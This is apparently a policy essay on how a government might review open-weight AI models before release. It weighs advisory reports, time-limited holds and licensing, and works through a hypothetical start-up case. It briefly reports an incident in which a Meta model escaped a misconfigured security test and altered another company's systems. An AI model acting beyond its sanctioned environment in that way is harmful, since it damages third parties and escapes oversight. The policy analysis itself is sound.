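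During these stages, defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a copy, and the company can see what people try to misuse it for. Access would widen only when the evidence supported it, and the weights might never be published. But Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify the next step or what would stop the process. Until it does, the company can move to the next stage whenever it likes. A legal hold would have to set those conditions.

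Some developers already hold back weights voluntarily. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights at launch but only previewed Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing. Meta offered its Muse Spark 1.1 model through an API from July 9, 2026 and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. In August, Meta disclosed that an outside testing company had misconfigured the system during a security test, which let version 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that public weights are no reason to test version 1.2 less strictly. The incident also supports a hosted period before weights are released, because Meta learned of the problem while it could still change or withdraw the model.

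The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 worked much like a partial hold on a closed model. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8, within about two weeks.

A statute would have to specify which kinds of release an order covers. In a draft law, Ball distinguishes between a hosted service, an open-weight release, an open-source release that includes code and training data, and a model that runs on the user's own device. An order could cover only some of these. It would probably have to treat on-device models with care, because someone might extract the weights from a phone.

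A monitored service costs money, and a university group may not have the servers or staff to run one. A competitor can also copy some of the model's capabilities by training its own model on the service's answers. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. A company that earns money from the service may also be in no hurry to end the hold.

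### Findings, advisers and appeals

An environmental impact statement has influence mainly because people can read it. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to disclose the results of an evaluation and how they responded. Anthropic's proposal would let outside evaluators publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. Redaction is the usual weakness of such disclosures. Khan thinks the security and trade-secret exceptions in OpenAI's blueprint could cover almost anything, and recommends filing a complete copy with a regulator.

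Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests and check the evaluator's findings, which outsiders can't do with a drug company's trials. But if the model is blocked, the weights stay private and outsiders can't check the findings that led to the decision. Decisions to block a model therefore need more independent scrutiny when they are made than decisions to allow its release.

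Independent scrutiny of advanced AI is hard to find. The FDA can recruit advisers from among many doctors who don't work for the company under review, whereas much of the expertise on advanced AI is in a few laboratories. Khan notes that letting developers hire their own auditors creates an obvious conflict of interest, and that with only about five leading laboratories, the government might do the audits itself more quickly. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that developers can't shop for a lenient one.

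People who work for companies with closed models also have a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that these companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Employees of competitors with closed models should probably not vote on a panel that judges an open-weight model, even though they may know the subject best.

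An appeal is only useful if it ends while the model is still worth publishing. A year of litigation may leave a drug's value intact but not a model's. Anthropic proposes fast-tracked review and, for imminent catastrophic risks, provisional orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. If such an order blocked the release of weights, the court would have to rule before it lapsed.

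### Who answers for a modified model?

No agency could test every variant that people make of a popular open-weight model, so the law needs a rule for them.

Ball's draft treats anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. This settles who is responsible, but on its own it would give a student the same status as a large company. A size threshold would exempt the student. Anthropic's proposed duties, for example, apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most people who modify models would then escape review, so the evaluator of the original model has to assess what others could turn it into.

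The original developer's later versions are easier to cover. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new public report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Publishing the weights of a hosted model would seem to meet the second condition, since the download doesn't include the service's filters. A law could explicitly treat publishing the weights as a new release, even if they are unchanged from the hosted version.

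### What transfers badly

Recall is the clearest example of a feature that would not transfer well. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power and its record of success drop considerably once a drug is on sale. For published weights, the nearest equivalent to a recall is an order to hosting sites to remove them or limit access, which NTIA's 2024 *Recommendations* mentions. Such an order would not reach copies already downloaded.

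After approval, doctors and insurers can also refuse a drug they distrust, which the AI Now Institute calls a second line of defence. AI has few such checks. Khan adds that incident-reporting rules are written for developers that can see how people use their models, so in practice they exempt open-weight models. Hosting companies, security firms or the victims themselves would have to report incidents.

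A trial that lasted several years would end after the model it tested had been superseded. Drug trials also need a defined use and an agreed measure of success, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks the FDA's methods suit finished AI products better than the underlying models, and that financial regulation, which tests for known patterns of crisis, may be a better guide for the models. A hosted period provides some evidence from real use, but it has no comparison group, and a careful attacker may wait until the weights are released.

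Numerical risk estimates also transfer badly, because nobody can estimate how often people will misuse a model the way engineers estimate how often generators fail. NTIA suggested a more modest method, in which officials choose indicators for each danger, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare a response in advance. One good indicator is what the best closed models can do. NTIA calls the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". AISI estimates this at four to seven months for hacking, which is roughly how long officials have to prepare a test.

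### Published advice only

Supporters of advisory review can argue that the science of evaluation is not yet mature enough to justify a veto. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, while developers remain responsible for the decision to release. It argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and should have no single gatekeeper. The advice could still have consequences, because federal agencies would refuse to use models that had not had a recognised evaluation, and developers would remain liable for severe harm.

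People who value open models have a further reason to prefer advisory review. In an industry letter from August, Microsoft (2026) calls prohibition the wrong response to the risks of open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. NTIA also warned that a ban on publication in 2024 would have cut off much of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified.

Khan's main objection is that an evaluator who can't withhold permission can't stop a release. Publicity may embarrass the developer beforehand and a lawsuit may punish it later, but neither prevents a catastrophe. Liability looks especially weak for open weights. Microsoft concedes in its letter that modified versions are hard to trace, so a victim might never be able to show which model the attacker used.

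A supporter of advisory review could argue that a large company with government customers will rarely ignore a public warning. This is plausible, since *Science* and *Nature* held back the H5N1 papers on advice alone. But Sarepta refused the FDA's request for several days, which is long enough to publish a model's weights. A supporter could also argue that Congress can add a stronger power later, but that would be too late if Congress acted only after a released model had done the damage.

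### A time-limited hold

The argument for a hold is that officials may be worried enough to want another test but not sure enough to forbid a release. They would have to give reasons, the order would expire, and the public could use the hosted model in the meantime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. One remedy it suggests, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, is clearly suspensive.

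For open-weight models, outside review and any ban would have to come before release. Anthropic's proposed framework would have outside evaluators regularly review a developer's risk reports, which come out at least every six months. It does not clearly require that review before each release, so a developer might publish weights before an outsider had looked at the reports. Banning the developer's next model would not recall the weights it had already published.

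Opponents expect a hold to lead to stricter regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that mandatory testing would push the government towards licensing and burden small developers most. It adds that people's modifications could make a test of the original model out of date within days, and that the test would give users a misleading sense of official approval. The FDA's record gives some support to the concern that holds can become more restrictive, since a few trials reportedly never come off hold.

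Congress could address much of this in the statute by allowing one hold per version and requiring a court to approve any extension. It could exempt small developers, though some of them may publish dangerous models. The point about variants has only a partial answer. A test that includes hostile fine-tuning will stay valid longer than one that doesn't, but someone may later connect the model to a tool that didn't exist at the time of the test. Officials should therefore never describe the end of a hold as approval.

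### A licence

Supporters of licensing can argue that a company has the strongest reason to produce evidence when it can't sell without it. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology firms can treat ordinary fines as a routine expense. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for an independent evaluation before every launch of an advanced model to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?"

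A licence need not involve a long wait after training. While the model was still in training, the agency and the developer could agree on the requirements and a test for each, much as American regulators do when they certify a new type of aircraft. Once training ended, the developer would run the tests and the agency would check them.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against FDA-style approval for AI. It argues that officials become too cautious because hardly anyone blames them for the deaths that delay causes, and that large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand the delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't. It recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats instead.

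It also contrasts the short life of a model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. That comparison is unfair, because most of those years go to laboratory work and trials, and the FDA usually aims to finish its review in about a year. Still, a year would be most of a model's life, so AI licensing would have to be far quicker. A supporter could add that very few models would need a licence. The AI Now Institute's doubt about general-purpose models is harder to answer, because no developer can prove that a model is safe in every use. A developer can prove that a model passed certain tests, but a licence based on those tests would guarantee less than Third Way's question requires.

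Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a review intended to increase the number of open models. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The proposal would grant it to those that agree to publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once the models pass an independent risk evaluation. Laboratories that wanted the protection would then have a reason to build models that could pass. But a laboratory that preferred to keep its models closed might not mind failing, unless it would lose the protection after repeated failures.

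### One model under three laws

Suppose an American start-up finishes an open-weight model in early 2027. On March 1 it gives the weights to a government evaluator, which has 30 days to evaluate the model. The company plans to open a hosted service on March 15 and publish the weights on April 5.

On March 24 the evaluator removes the model's refusals and lets it attack a simulated company network. It succeeds in six of ten attempts. The start-up objects that someone had mistakenly left passwords in a shared folder, which made the network too easy to break into. The evaluator agrees to a retest, and on April 9 the model still breaks into the corrected network in three of ten attempts.

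The start-up then goes back to an earlier copy of the model and repeats the last stage of training without the hacking exercises. The new version is ready on April 28. Even after hostile fine-tuning, it breaks into the network in only one of 20 attempts. But a foreign rival published the weights of a similar model on April 20, and that model breaks into the same network in two of 10 attempts.

If the law provides only for published advice, the evaluator issues its report on March 31 with the start-up's objection attached. The start-up could wait for the second test, but it believes the first was wrong and publishes the weights on April 5. Four days later it learns that the danger was real, though smaller than reported. It publishes a repaired version on April 28, but people who downloaded the original can keep using it if they prefer it.

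Under a time-limited hold, the agency orders the start-up on March 31 to keep the weights private for three weeks, while the service continues. The agency asks a court for more time, and the hearing is on April 21, a day after the rival's release. The start-up argues that its own weights would no longer add any danger. The agency answers that ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally capable, and that the repair will be ready in only a week. The judge could rule either way, but suppose she extends the hold to May 12. The evaluator tests the repaired version, and the agency lifts the hold on May 7.

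Under a licence that covers every kind of release, the service can't open in March. The second test doesn't help, because the start-up agreed during training to a limit of one success in 20. The rival's release doesn't help either, since the legal question is whether this model meets its own requirements. The agency treats the repaired version as a new submission, repeats all the tests, including those for biology, and approves it on June 21.

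| | Published advice | Time-limited hold | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service opens | March 15 | March 15 | June 21 |
| Original weights published | April 5 | Never | Never |
| Repaired weights published | April 28 | May 7 | June 21 |
| Delay to the planned release of weights | None | 32 days | 77 days |

The hold delays the start-up by 32 days, but it keeps this level of hacking ability from would-be downloaders for only 15 days, because the rival then publishes. Those 15 days could be worthwhile if defenders use the service to repair their systems. Under the licence, defenders would have no access to the model before June, but the full set of tests might reveal a biological danger that the shorter retest missed.

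The hold's effect depended largely on when the rival published. The hold would have achieved very little if the rival had published in March, but would have kept the ability out of circulation for more than five months if the rival had waited until late September. The disputed test could also have ended differently. If the model had failed every attempt on the corrected network, the agency could have lifted the hold on April 9, and the start-up would have lost four days because of someone else's mistake.
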